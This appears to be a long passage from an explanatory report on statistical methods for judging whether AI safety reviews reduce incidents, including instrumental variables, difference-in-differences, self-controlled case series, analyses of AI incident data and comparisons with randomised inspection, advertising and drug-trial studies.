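The California Department of Technology's review could affect both problems. The department must consider whether a developer can tell, before training starts, that the law will apply. A clearer rule makes both compliance and avoidance easier. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and such verification would help analysts.

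### Several duties at one cutoff

Even a clear jump in incidents at a legal threshold might not be caused by reviews. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes how laws in California, New York and Illinois combine transparency rules, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A model that crosses the threshold may become subject to all of these at once. The reporting duty also makes incidents above the threshold more likely to be recorded.

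The analyst could still estimate the effect of the whole law by using the jump in incidents at the legal threshold without dividing it by the jump in the share of systems reviewed. That estimate would help a legislature decide whether to keep the law, but a company deciding whether to pay for a red-team exercise would learn little from it.

Legal thresholds may change. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to update both the values and, if needed, what they measure. They also count the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If California changed its cutoff, models between the old and new values would gain or lose duties without changing in size. Analysts could follow those models over time, which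 would avoid some of the problems of comparing different models at a fixed threshold.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is *weak* if it barely changes the chance of a review relative to the random variation in the data. Analysts measure its strength with the first-stage F-statistic. With one instrument, this is the squared ratio of the difference in review rates to its standard error. In the worked example it is about 103, so reviewer workload is a strong instrument. The confidence interval there is wide because incidents are rare and only 30% of systems are compliers.

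If free reviewers raised the review rate by only five points, from 37.5% to 42.5%, F would be about 2.6. A direct effect of 0.5 points would then shift the estimate by 10 points instead of 1.7. Detecting the same complier effect would take about 385,000 systems.

Using many weak instruments, such as one for each of 50 reviewers, also biases two-stage least squares towards the plain comparison. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the remaining bias is roughly the plain comparison's bias divided by the expected F-statistic. In the worked example, the plain comparison's bias is 6.0 points, the distance from −4.7 to +1.3. With an expected F of 3, about 2.0 points would remain, and the estimate would be around −2.7. The popular rule that F should exceed 10 comes from this approximation, because an F above 10 keeps the bias below about a tenth of its original size.

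Chyn and colleagues advise against using that rule to decide which results to report. An analyst who tries several instruments and keeps those that pass will tend to select ones that looked strong by luck, which can make the distortion worse. UJIVE avoids most of the bias even when F is small, but its confidence intervals can still mislead if the instruments are very weak.

The *Anderson–Rubin* method gives reliable confidence intervals whether the instrument is weak or strong. The analyst picks a possible effect, say −10 points, and subtracts it from the outcome of every reviewed system. If −10 is correct, the adjusted outcomes should be the same on average in free and busy periods. The analyst repeats this test for other values, and the interval consists of the values that the test does not reject.

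With the strong instrument and 1,000 systems, the Anderson–Rubin method gives an interval of −15.9 to +6.0 points, almost the same as the ordinary one. With the weak instrument, the ordinary interval runs from about −69 to +60 points, while the Anderson–Rubin method does not rule out any effect size. The Anderson–Rubin result better reflects the uncertainty, since data with so little variation in reviews contain almost no information about their effect.

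### Sensitivity analysis for the instrument

Nobody can prove exclusion, so analysts should show how the estimate changes when it fails. The simplest way is to assume a range of direct effects and recalculate the estimate for each. If a busy period raises incident risk by $\delta$ points through a route other than review, the corrected estimate in the worked example is $(-1.4+\delta)/0.30$.

| Direct effect of a busy period on incident risk (points) | Corrected effect on compliers (points) |
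|---|---|
| −0.5 | −6.3 |
| 0 | −4.7 |
| +0.5 | −3.0 |
| +1.0 | −1.3 |
| +1.4 | 0 |

A busy period could plausibly add 1.4 percentage points to the risk through hurried reviews, tired engineers or riskier launches, since that is about a fifth of the overall incident rate of 7.2%.

Hait describes software that computes a version of the robustness value for instruments. It treats the problem as an omitted variable related to both the instrument and the outcome systems would have had without treatment. In the worked example, a variable that explained about 2.7% of the variation in each would reduce the estimate to zero. The software combines this with Anderson–Rubin intervals, so the result remains valid when the instrument is weak, though the interval may be unbounded. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the estimate of −4.7 but would not raise the 2.7%.

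## Comparing incident rates before and after a review

If no convincing instrument is available, an analyst can compare each system's incident rates before and after its review. A chatbot that answers medical questions deals with a risky subject in both periods, so the subject cannot explain a change in its incident rate. The same is true of every other fixed trait, including traits nobody recorded.

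Suppose the analyst in the worked example also had records for the previous year, when the same systems were in use and nobody had reviewed them. If the underlying risks were the same in both years, the 400 systems that developers went on to review would have had 64 incidents in the first year and 32 in the second. The fall in their incident rate from 16.0% to 8.0% is the effect on the reviewed, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing any hazard levels.

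The comparison cannot remove the influence of anything that changed between the two years, such as the number of users, the underlying model or the quality of the logs. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about medical studies that compare patients with themselves, which have benefits but rely on strong assumptions that researchers cannot always verify.

The method also needs a period of use before the review. Developers do many safety reviews before release, when a system has no public record to compare with. Before-and-after methods therefore work better for audits of products already in use, repeat reviews, and policies that cover a whole company or market.

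### Regression to the mean

A before-and-after comparison can be badly wrong if developers review systems because of recent incidents. Suppose 1,000 identical systems each average 0.5 incidents a year, following a Poisson distribution. By chance, about 90 systems have two or more incidents in the first year. Their developers review them, but the reviews have no effect.

| | Systems | Incidents in year 1 | Incidents in year 2 | Change |
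|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more incidents, then reviewed | 90 | 197 (2.2 each) | 45 (0.5 each) | −77% |
| None or one, not reviewed | 910 | 303 (0.33 each) | 455 (0.5 each) | +50% |
| All systems | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

The reviewed systems had an unlucky year followed by an ordinary one, an example of *regression to the mean*. A developer who saw only the first row would think the reviews had prevented three quarters of the incidents.

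Speed cameras are a well-studied example. British authorities installed many cameras at sites that had just had unusually high numbers of casualties, so some of the later fall in casualties would have happened anyway (Allsop, 2010, *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*). Allsop calls allowing for this "important but hard to estimate". After allowing for it and for the national downward trend, Allsop still judged that cameras at more than 4,000 sites had prevented about 3,600 injury collisions in a year. Official Scottish bulletins compared the three years before installation with the latest three years without any such allowance, and Transport Scotland later acknowledged that this did not give a reliable estimate of the cameras' effect.

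*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier estimates ranged from no effect to a 55% reduction in collisions, partly because researchers used different methods. Its doubly robust estimate was a 15% reduction. The researchers could model how authorities chose camera sites because formal criteria existed, but AI developers seldom publish their criteria for choosing which systems to review.

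### Interrupted time series

With many months of data, an analyst can separate the effect of a policy from a trend that was already under way. This design is called an *interrupted time series*. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for measures that start at a clearly defined time and cover a whole population. The usual model, as corrected in Lopez Bernal and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2020), is

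$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1T+\beta_2X_t+\beta_3(T-T_0)X_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of incidents in month $t$, $T$ is the time since the start of the data, and $T_0$ is when the policy began. $X_t$ is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the trend before the policy, $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump when it began, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend.

Suppose a company starts with 30 incidents a month, and the monthly number falls by 0.5 each month for four years. After two years the company begins to review all its products, but the reviews have no effect. The monthly average is 23.8 in the first two years and 11.8 in the last two, so a plain comparison would suggest that reviews halved the number of incidents. The regression would correctly estimate both $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ as zero.

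Analysts should decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a change in trend or both. Lopez Bernal and colleagues call this step essential and say researchers often omit it. Compulsory reviews of new releases, for example, might reduce incidents only gradually, as reviewed products replace older ones. Incident counts in neighbouring months tend to be similar, and *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* explains that analysts usually have to adjust for this. Otherwise they may treat one bad spell as several independent pieces of evidence.

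The estimated effect of a review still includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If the company also replaced its base model that month, the data would show one jump with two possible causes.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can show what would have happened without the reviews. The *difference-in-differences* estimate is the change among reviewed systems minus the change among unreviewed ones:

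$$\{E[Y_{\text{after}}\mid R=1]-E[Y_{\text{before}}\mid R=1]\}-\{E[Y_{\text{after}}\mid R=0]-E[Y_{\text{before}}\mid R=0]\}.$$

It equals the effect on the reviewed if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without any reviews:

$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid R=1]=E[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid R=0].$$

The *parallel-trends* assumption is that, without the reviews, the gap in incident rates between the reviewed systems and the others would have stayed constant. It can hold even if the reviewed systems are far more dangerous. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the reviewed systems without their reviews.

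In the worked example, suppose the risks without a review were 25% and 5% in the first year and the usual 20% and 4% in the second, because better base models cut every system's risk by a fifth.

| | Year before, no reviews | Year of the example | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed systems (400) | 80 incidents (20.0%) | 32 (8.0%) | −12.0 | 0.40 |
| Unreviewed systems (600) | 50 incidents (8.3%) | 40 (6.7%) | −1.7 | 0.80 |
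| Comparison of the two | | | −10.3 | 0.50 |

The before-and-after change of −12.0 points overstates the true effect of −8.0 points, because the risk among the reviewed systems would have fallen by 4.0 points even without reviews. Difference-in-differences reduces this error but does not remove it. The method assumes parallel trends, but without reviews the risk among the other systems would have fallen by only 1.7 points.

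The ratios give the right answer because the better models cut both groups' risks by the same proportion. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* compares collisions this way, dividing the after-to-before ratio at camera sites by the ratio at comparison sites. If the groups start at different levels and incident rates are changing, the groups cannot have both equal changes in points and equal percentage changes, so an analyst has to decide which is more plausible.

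Adding a comparison group does not correct for regression to the mean. In the example of 1,000 identical systems, the unreviewed group's incidents rose by half because its earlier count had been low by chance. Dividing the reviewed group's after-to-before ratio by the unreviewed group's gives 0.23 / 1.50 = 0.15, so a useless review would seem to prevent 85% of incidents, compared with 77% when using the reviewed group alone.

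The analyst could instead compare the reviewed systems with unreviewed ones that also had two or more incidents, if there were any. Both groups' averages would fall back to 0.5, and the estimate would be correct. But *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Suppose reviewed systems always average 1.0 incidents a year and unreviewed ones 0.5, and reviews have no effect. An analyst who matches the two groups on last year's incidents will select unreviewed systems that had unusually many incidents that year. The average for those systems will fall from 1.0 to 0.5 the next year while the reviewed systems stay at 1.0, and reviews will seem to double the incident rate.

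### Reviews at different times

Developers rarely review all their products on the same day. This *staggered adoption* lets an analyst compare systems reviewed in March with systems reviewed later or never reviewed.

Systems reviewed earlier are a poor comparison group because their incident rates may still be falling. Suppose a review prevents two incidents in the first year and four in the second, as engineers finish the repairs. Newly reviewed systems would have two fewer incidents than the year before, and so would systems reviewed a year earlier, so comparing the two groups would give an estimated effect of zero even though the reviews worked.

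In *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, Shahn (2022) simulated 10 million subjects to test which comparison groups work when earlier outcomes influence who gets treated. In two of the three kinds of data, regression to the mean broke parallel trends with every comparison group. In the third, the outcome followed a random walk, meaning that bad luck persisted instead of fading. Parallel trends then held when the comparison group was all subjects not yet treated, but not when it was only those never treated or only those treated later.

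The never-treated group is not a valid comparison group because its members are selected on what happens later. If each incident makes a review more likely, a system that goes five years without a review has probably had no incidents in that time either. Its good record would be due partly to how the analyst chose the group.

Shahn concludes that difference-in-differences is typically not credible when past outcomes influence treatment, and may be better suited to studying a treatment's unintended consequences. It may therefore be more reliable for measuring whether AI safety reviews delay product launches than whether they prevent incidents.

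### Bounds on departures from parallel trends

Researchers often check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the treatment. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth turned this check into a sensitivity analysis. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes the idea behind it, which is that the trends after treatment cannot be "too different" from those before. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' trends in the absence of treatment, one version assumes that

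$$|\delta_{\text{after}}|\le M\times\max|\delta_{\text{before}}|.$$

At $M=0$, trends are exactly parallel. At $M=1$, they can depart from parallel after treatment by as much as the largest departure before it. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), a medical study that uses the method, reports intervals for values of $M$ from 0 to 2.

Suppose the worked example had one more year of earlier data, with every risk another quarter higher. The reviewed systems would have started at 25.0% and the unreviewed ones at 10.4%. Between the two years without reviews, the reviewed group's risk fell by 2.9 points more than the other group's. The analyst would then get these ranges around the estimate of −10.3:

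| $M$ | Range for the effect on the reviewed (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3 |
| 0.5 | −11.8 to −8.9 |
| 1 | −13.3 to −7.4 |
| 2 | −16.2 to −4.5 |

The range for $M=1$ includes the true effect of −8.0. The estimate would reach zero only if the departure were about 3.5 times as large as the earlier one, so the conclusion that reviews help is fairly robust. These ranges leave out sampling error, but Rambachan and Roth's intervals account for it and tend to be wider when the earlier trends are uncertain, as they would be for most AI incidents.

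Their second version assumes that the earlier difference in trends continues in a straight line, give or take a chosen amount $M$. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that $M=0$ means exact linear extrapolation. In the example, that gives −10.3 + 2.9 = −7.4, which is close to the truth.

Extrapolation can make the estimate worse when incidents prompt the reviews. Among the 1,000 identical systems, the 90 reviewed ones would have averaged 0.5 incidents in the year before their bad year. Compared with the other systems, their average rose by 1.85 incidents and then fell by 1.85. Linear extrapolation would predict a further rise of 1.85, so the reviews would appear to have prevented 3.7 incidents per system, double the error without extrapolation. The first version with $M=1$ gives a range of −3.7 to 0, which only just includes the true effect of zero.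 *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the first version to let an analyst weight some earlier periods more than others. Here it would be unwise to put most of the weight on the year that triggered the reviews.

### Self-controlled case series

The *self-controlled case series* uses only systems that had at least one incident. Medical researchers developed it to study side effects of drugs and vaccines. It could be useful for AI because incident databases do not list systems without incidents.

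Suppose a system has an underlying rate of $\lambda$ incidents a day, and a review multiplies that rate by $\rho$. The analyst observes the system for $b$ days, the last $d$ of them after its review. The expected number of incidents is $\lambda(b-d)$ before the review and $\rho\lambda d$ after it, so the share that occurs after the review is

$$\frac{\rho d}{\rho d+(b-d)}.$$

The rate $\lambda$ cancels out, along with every fixed trait that multiplies it. If $N_0$ incidents occur before the reviews and $N_1$ after them, the estimate in the simplest case, given by Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, is

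$$\hat\rho=\frac{N_1}{N_0}\times\frac{b-d}{d}.$$

In the worked example without a market trend, the systems had 64 incidents in the year before their reviews and 32 in the year after, so the estimate is 32/64 × 365/365 = 0.50. The analyst needs only the dates of those 96 incidents and of the reviews. With the market trend, the estimate would be 32/80 = 0.40. The analyst could estimate that trend from incidents in unreviewed systems (40/50 = 0.80) and divide by it to get the correct value, 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.

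Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, set out four assumptions. Each could fail for AI.

- *The date of each incident is clear.* If a company notices an incident months later and records the wrong date, the analyst may place it on the wrong side of the review.
- *Incidents are rare or occur independently.* One software fault can cause a hundred leaks. The analyst could count only the first incident in each burst.
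- *An incident does not change the chance of a later review.* This is the hardest assumption to defend, since developers often order reviews in response to incidents.
- *An incident does not end the observation period.* A company may withdraw a product after serious harm, so there is no later period to observe.

For the 90 systems that developers reviewed after a bad year, the method would count 197 incidents before the reviews and 45 after, giving an estimate of 0.23. This is the same error as in the plain before-and-after comparison. Controlling for fixed traits does not help, because the systems were identical to begin with. Trang and colleagues give a similar medical example. Road accidents lead people to take painkillers, so the accidents cluster just before the drug use and the estimate is too low.

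Vaccine researchers often face the opposite problem, because people postpone vaccination when they are ill. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found fewer events than expected in the 28 days before vaccination and analysed those days separately. Whitaker and colleagues show that this adjustment can cause bias. In their example the vaccine has no effect, so the correct ratio is 1. If illness delays vaccination only briefly, the ordinary method gives 1 and the adjusted method gives 0.89. If illness pushes vaccination past the end of the study, the ordinary method gives 1.125 and the adjusted method gives 1.

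An analyst could leave out the bad year and use an earlier one as the baseline. For the 90 systems, this would correctly show no change. But if a system had really become more dangerous before its review, the earlier baseline would be too low and the review would look less useful than it was. The analyst could instead start observing at treatment and compare the first weeks with later ones. This suits a vaccine whose side effects soon pass, but a review is supposed to have lasting effects, which would also affect the later weeks.

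Closer monitoring after a review can also distort the result. Trang and colleagues describe a check from vaccine research that uses a period when people are still alert to side effects but the vaccine is unlikely to cause them. For AI, the equivalent period could be the days between a review and the first repair. A jump in recorded incidents during those days would suggest that staff were watching more closely.

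### When updates change the system

All these methods assume that a system's hidden traits stay the same or change in a way the analyst can model. But developers update AI products often, and a new version may have new abilities under the same name. An update can even be the reason for the review. Suppose 100 low-hazard systems in the worked example gained abilities that made them high-hazard, so their developers reviewed them. Their risk would be 4% before the update and 10% after the update and review. The review would seem to have multiplied the risk by 2.5, when in fact it halved it, because the new versions would have had a 20% risk without review.

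Trang and colleagues cite a medical case of this kind. Penicillin has no established link with blood clots, but it looked harmful in a self-controlled study because doctors prescribe it for respiratory infections, which raise the risk of clots. Comparing patients with themselves didn't remove this bias, because the infection was new.

Analysts can treat each version as a separate system, but then a version reviewed before release has no pre-review incident rate for comparison. If two products receive the same update and developers review only one, difference-in-differences can remove the update's effect, provided that repairs prompted by the review don't spread to the other product.

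The date of the change may also be unclear. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to limit misuse of Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and sent owners an update. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 subsequent crashes. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, owners had to opt in to the remedy and could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators could find no difference between the driver warnings before and after the update. An analyst who counted every car as "treated" from December would include some whose behaviour had hardly changed. The analyst would also need the miles driven, as well as the crash counts, to tell whether the crash rate changed.

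### Driverless-car events

Abraham and colleagues applied before-and-after comparisons to the AI Incident Database. For driverless cars, they chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. None of the events was a safety review. They compared average monthly incidents in the six months before and after each event, measured the difference in standard deviations, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. No change was statistically significant.

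The direction of the changes was close to random. Of the eight events expected to reduce incidents, three were followed by a fall, four by a rise and one by no clear change. Of the nine expected to increase incidents, three were followed by a rise, four by a fall and two by no clear change. Incidents fell by 1.17 standard deviations after the first US federal policy on driverless cars and rose by 1.97 after the second.

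Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies react so quickly to crashes that the following six months include both the shock and the response. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. Both events fall in the same month, so they share one estimate, −0.68, and the method cannot separate their effects. Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. In the paper's forecasting model, the effect of an unusual month disappeared almost completely by the next one.

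The tests also had little chance of finding an effect. The database averages about 0.6 driverless-car incidents a month, or 3.5 in six months, so a policy that halved the rate would prevent fewer than two of those. The rise after Cruise's suspension was 0.37 standard deviations, or about two extra incidents. Cruise had stopped driving its cars, so the fall in its mandatory collision reports is not evidence that the cars became safer.

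### The deepfake series

The deepfake analysis appears to give a clearer result. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They had no count of deepfakes in use, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight free software tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and adjusted for public attention with Google searches for "deepfake". They then compared incidents with the number this model predicted, in the three months before and after each of 22 events. These are the results they chose to show:

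| Event | Date | Change (standard deviations) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California law AB 730 | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
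| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that TikTok's policy worked because a platform can control what its users post, while broad government frameworks cannot reach anonymous users of free software. They also describe the results as temporal associations and warn that other events may have occurred during the three-month windows.

The evidence for an effect of TikTok's policy is weak. The database had only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so each three-month window would contain about one. The measure is a logarithm, which is undefined for a month with no incidents, so the result may depend heavily on how the analysts treated such months. When they searched for turning points, they placed the start of the low period in July 2020, a month before the policy, and they label the first 15 months of that period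 "COVID-era suppression".

After Facebook's contest for researchers to build better deepfake detectors, incidents rose by almost exactly as much as they fell after TikTok's policy. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led to more discoveries of deepfakes. If more attention can explain the rise, less attention could explain the fall, and the Google adjustment may not capture either change. Abraham and colleagues also grouped events into four waves with six-month windows. Incidents rose significantly after the first two waves, which they link to an existing upward trend. Comparing two averages cannot account for such a trend, which an interrupted time series could have modelled.

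The later null results do not show that government frameworks fail. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025, so a three-month window around August 2024 could not capture their effect.

A comparison group would help evaluate TikTok's policy. If the policy worked, deepfake incidents on TikTok should have fallen relative to those on other platforms, which faced the same pandemic and much the same press attention. But the database contains only about one incident every three or four months across all platforms, which is too few to make that comparison.

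## Observational estimates checked against randomised experiments

An analyst cannot confirm the assumptions behind any of these methods from AI records alone. In other fields, researchers have tested similar methods by comparing their results with those of randomised experiments.

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether the standard statistical methods of the time could reproduce the result of a randomised experiment. A US job-training programme had selected its trainees by lot, which gave a reliable estimate of its effect. LaLonde used the standard methods to compare the trainees with people from general surveys instead, and mostly failed to reproduce that estimate. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews the research since then and concludes that such methods sometimes succeed, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they will.

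### Workplace inspections in California

Workplace inspections resemble AI safety reviews because an inspector looks for hazards and the firm then has to fix them. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no evidence of harm to sales, employment or firms' survival.

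Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress why earlier research had not settled whether inspections reduce injuries. None of the earlier studies was randomised, and inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so such studies can suffer from both confounding by indication and regression to the mean. Most found that injuries fell after at least some inspections, but several older ones found no relation.

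The choice of injury records mattered too. Firms keep injury logs for the regulator, and inspectors often tell them to make the logs more complete, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real injuries fall. After the regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, very large manufacturing plants reported injury rates more than twice as high as before. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to record those differently.

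The study was not a full randomised trial because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the firms, so they matched controls on industry, region and size. CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that rates research, therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and its causal evidence as "moderate". The inspected firms and the controls did have similar injury rates and trends before the inspections.

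Levine's testimony also covered a federal scheme that recognises firms with good safety programmes. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industry's average, but membership requires a below-average injury rate. Even if the programmes had no effect, firms that happened to have few injuries after starting one could join, and the others could not. An AI safety certificate that required a clean incident record would look effective for the same reason.

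### Federal workplace inspections

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US federal inspection programme that used a lottery. Each year OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, listed workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software chose at random which workplaces to visit. The lottery assigned 6,977 of the 16,141 workplace entries in the study to an inspection.

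Inspectors visited almost none of the unassigned workplaces in the year of the lottery, but OSHA drew up new lists every year, so they could still be inspected later. Four years later, inspectors had visited 78% of the assigned workplaces and 28% of the others. Assignment to inspection reduced serious injuries by about 3.5% to 4%. An actual inspection reduced them by an estimated 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries over five years.

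Johnson and colleagues also ran a regression discontinuity study on the programme. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for being listed were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Comparing the two groups gave a 21.7% reduction in serious injuries, more than double the experimental estimate. The researchers suggest the estimates may differ because the regression discontinuity estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff and covers only the following year. The estimate is also imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference.

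Some workplaces above the cutoff faced a higher risk of inspection but never had one, and injuries there did not fall. The threat of an inspection therefore seems to have had little effect, perhaps because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived. AI developers might react differently if they knew a review was likely.

The researchers estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked almost as well.

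### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, random inspections of industrial plants achieved much less than inspections the regulator chose. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which normally chose which plants to inspect, to double the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of plants. The researchers required the regulator to assign these extra inspections at random.

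The experiment described in the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues covered 960 plants over two years. Compliance with pollution standards was four percentage points higher among plants in the extra-inspection group (p = 0.087), and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

The likely reason is that the regulator largely reserved its severe penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit. The extra inspections found many plants over the limit, but no more of these extreme polluters. The regulator was already concentrating on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one.

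Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's decisions, using the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio depends on the model, because the experiment did not measure it directly. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so even its chosen inspections could have been better targeted.

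The effect of review on the systems that developers chose to review may therefore not hold for the others. Measuring only the inspections that the Gujarat regulator chose would have greatly overstated the benefit of inspecting every plant more often. The worked example has a similar gap, of 8.0 points against 3.3. The gap would be wider if developers, like the regulator, acted only on the most alarming findings.

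Fines may also explain why random inspections did more in the United States. When OSHA inspectors found a violation, the agency typically fined the workplace, even if it was not among the very worst.

### Advertising experiments at Facebook

The inspection studies show the effects of randomly assigned inspections, but they offer only a limited test of statistical adjustment. The largest such test comes from advertising, where *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 experiments on Facebook to check whether detailed records could replace random assignment.

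In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advert's target audience into a test group and a control group. Nobody in the control group saw the advert, while 77% of the test group did in the median experiment. Whether someone in the test group saw it depended partly on how often they used Facebook and on which advertiser won the automatic auction for each advertising space.

The researchers used the random groups to estimate the advert's effect on the people who saw it. They then imitated an observational study by discarding the control group and comparing people in the test group who saw the advert with those who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, including age, interests, past activity and Facebook's own predictions of how each person would respond.

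They tried propensity-score matching and double machine learning (a doubly robust method), both from the earlier section on adjustment. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage increase in an action, such as a purchase, among people who saw the advert.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
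| Middle, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying the product | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning typically estimated the effect of adverts to be several times its actual size. The method removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the comparisons, but in about one in five, its estimate was further from the experimental result than the unadjusted estimate was.

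Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook did not keep all the information that determined who saw each advert in its auctions, so the analysts could not fully adjust for it. Analysts face the same problem when AI developers do not record why they ordered a review.

In an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) also tested a common argument in sensitivity analysis, that a hidden trait is unlikely to be stronger than the recorded ones. They calculated how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the gap between the observational and experimental results. In some of the experiments, it would have needed more explanatory power than all the recorded traits together.

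### Drug trials and insurance records

Medical researchers have had more success. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims data. For each trial, they selected patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the treatments. They matched the patients on more than 100 traits and published their plan before analysing the outcomes.

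The correlation between the trial results and the insurance results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For example, one trial of a diabetes drug found a 13% lower rate of cardiovascular events. The estimate from the insurance records was a 43% lower rate before matching and 18% after.

The agreement was better than at Facebook partly because the researchers chose trials they expected to be able to reproduce, with the important patient traits on record. Another reason is that most of the trials compared one active drug with another. Doctors usually give two drugs for the same disease to similar patients, whereas patients who receive a drug may differ greatly from those who receive nothing.

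The correlation between the trial results and the estimates from insurance records was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate most closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although they defined these groups only after the main analysis. In a trial of treatments for COPD, a lung disease, the risk ratio was 0.85, but the estimate from insurance records was 1.13. Unlike patients in ordinary care, patients in the trial had to stop their usual medication when it began. The two studies may therefore have measured different effects, so hidden confounding is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

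A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 pairs, each made up of a randomised trial and an observational imitation of it. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closest imitations. The results were similar on average, but in 17% of pairs the two estimates differed by a factor of more than about 1.4.

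Most of these researchers already knew the trial's result, which could have influenced what they published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial. Those observational studies tended to overstate the benefits of treatment considerably. However, Wang and Schneeweiss's team predicted the results of two unfinished trials, and both predictions agreed with the eventual findings.

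### What transfers to AI

AI safety reviews resemble the Facebook adverts more than the drug trials, because developers choose systems for reasons outsiders cannot see and analysts usually want to compare a review with no review. AI records also contain far fewer traits than Facebook's. A good statistical method is therefore unlikely to make up for missing information about why developers chose each system.

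However, the error may go in the other direction for safety reviews. Facebook shows adverts to people who are already likely to buy, which makes the adverts look more effective than they are, whereas reviews look less effective than they are if developers choose the more hazardous systems to review.

The medical results suggest that analysts may do better if they compare two kinds of review. For instance, they could compare systems that had a week of red-teaming with similar systems that had a week of automated tests. This would work best if developers chose between the two based on something like staff availability rather than the system's hazard. The comparison would show which kind of review prevents more incidents, but not whether either is better than no review.

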